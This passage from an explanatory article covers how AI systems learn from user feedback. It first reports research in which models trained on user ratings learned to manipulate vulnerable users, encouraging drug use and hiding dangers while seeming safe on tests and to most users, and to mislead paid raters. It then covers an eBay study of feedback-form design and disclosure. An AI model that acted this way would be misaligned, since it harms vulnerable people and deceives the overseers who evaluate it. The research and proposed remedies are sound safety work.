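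In another kind, users talked about harmful desires, such as taking drugs, and rewarded the model for supporting them. The model gave safe advice at first, but within a few rounds of training it learned to encourage these desires. It also learned to agree with extreme political opinions and to leave out the dangers when people asked whether to try something harmful.

Most real users would not reward such advice, so the researchers also mixed vulnerable users with users who gave sensible ratings. Even when only 2% were vulnerable, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful desires, while it behaved properly with almost everyone else. This would be hard to detect from average ratings. A tester who read 100 randomly chosen conversations would find two with vulnerable users on average, and would have a 13% chance of finding none.

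The obvious remedies did not work reliably. Adding safety examples to the training data barely reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the model's results on safety tests, so the model looked safer than it was. Using another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data worked somewhat better, but sometimes the model learned subtler manipulation instead. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for flattery and abusive language.

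These results show that such manipulation can happen, but they don't measure how often it happens in commercial products. The users were simulated, and the descriptions of vulnerable users strongly hinted that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Real people may give fewer clues, and companies combine ratings with other signals. But the researchers expect stronger training methods to make the manipulation more effective.

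Paying people to rate replies does not remove the problem either, because raters can reward only what they can judge. Williams and colleagues cite work by Wen and others from the same year, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead paid raters about factual and programming questions.

An operator could reduce the risk by using ratings to choose which conversations its staff read, with users' permission, instead of rewarding the model directly for good ratings. Staff could start with conversations that got a thumbs-down, which OpenAI says usually means something went wrong. They would also need to read some that got a thumbs-up, because the users a model has deceived most successfully may be the ones who approve.

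### How to ask for more useful feedback

A form where users can explain what was wrong gives an operator more information than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026), in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, studied such forms in a project with the online marketplace eBay. They inspected 40 products with generative AI features and compared the feedback tools in the 32 that had them. Then 24 eBay employees, including designers, engineers and lawyers, assessed 12 of the products, three each, and 13 eBay users tried a prototype form.

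The feedback tools were often hard to find. Some appeared only when the user moved the mouse over a reply or held a finger on it. When a reply included both text and a list of items for sale, people disagreed about which part the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons rated. Some forms used terms that meant little to users, such as "overactive refusal" or "being lazy". The mobile version of a product sometimes asked for different information from the web version, or for none.

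Feedback forms always offered categories for poor quality, but only sometimes for bias, harm or offensive content. Several people who had to report a serious problem ignored the thumbs buttons at first because they took them for a simple vote, and looked for another way to report it. An operator that counts only thumbs-down ratings may therefore miss serious problems more often than poor-quality replies.

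Frik and colleagues recommend putting clearly labelled thumb buttons directly below the reply. A click should open an optional form with six to eight common problems, an "Other" category and space for comments. Users should be able to select several problems at once and withdraw feedback they sent by mistake. A separate "Report a problem" link and a link to customer support would help people with more serious concerns.

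Users were unsure when to choose "unsafe" and often selected it together with "offensive", so the researchers suggest merging some categories. This would make the feedback form easier to complete, but staff would then have to read the comments to tell a biased answer from a rude one.

The study shows which forms people find clear, but it didn't test whether better forms lead to better AI. All 13 users were eBay customers, and the employees rated some of their own company's products. eBay funded the academic researchers, employed the other two team members and removed confidential information from the paper. The company plans to use a version of the prototype.

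### Are users told what happened to their feedback?

Most products that Frik and colleagues examined did not explain what would happen to feedback, whether the company would use it to train a model, or who would see it. Links marked "Learn more" mostly led to general policies. Sometimes a privacy notice appeared only after the user had clicked a thumb to give a rating, by which time the product had already sent it. Only two of the 13 people who tried the prototype mentioned that a form might also send information they had not entered, such as their location or purchase history.

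Some of the 13 participants doubted that anyone would read their comments or fix the problem. The prototype reassured them, partly because it seemed designed for AI and showed a thank-you message afterwards. But it was a mock-up, and eBay had not yet corrected anything in response to their comments. A polite message, like a control that does nothing, can increase people's trust without improving the system.

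Frik and colleagues suggest telling users that the company will take their feedback seriously, even if it is unlikely to reply. Users would have more reason to believe this if the company later published what it had changed. OpenAI did so after withdrawing its update, and admitted that it had said too little in its original release notes. Most faults get less attention, but a company could publish a short monthly list of the problems people reported most often, what it changed and what it decided to leave alone.

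YouTube or TikTok could show a user which topics she had rejected with a feedback button and what share of her recommendations they made up before and after she rejected them. If betting videos had fallen from 30% to 5% and then risen to 20%, she could see that the button had worked for a while and decide whether to use it again. At present, researchers need thousands of volunteers or a set of automated accounts to find out whether these buttons work.
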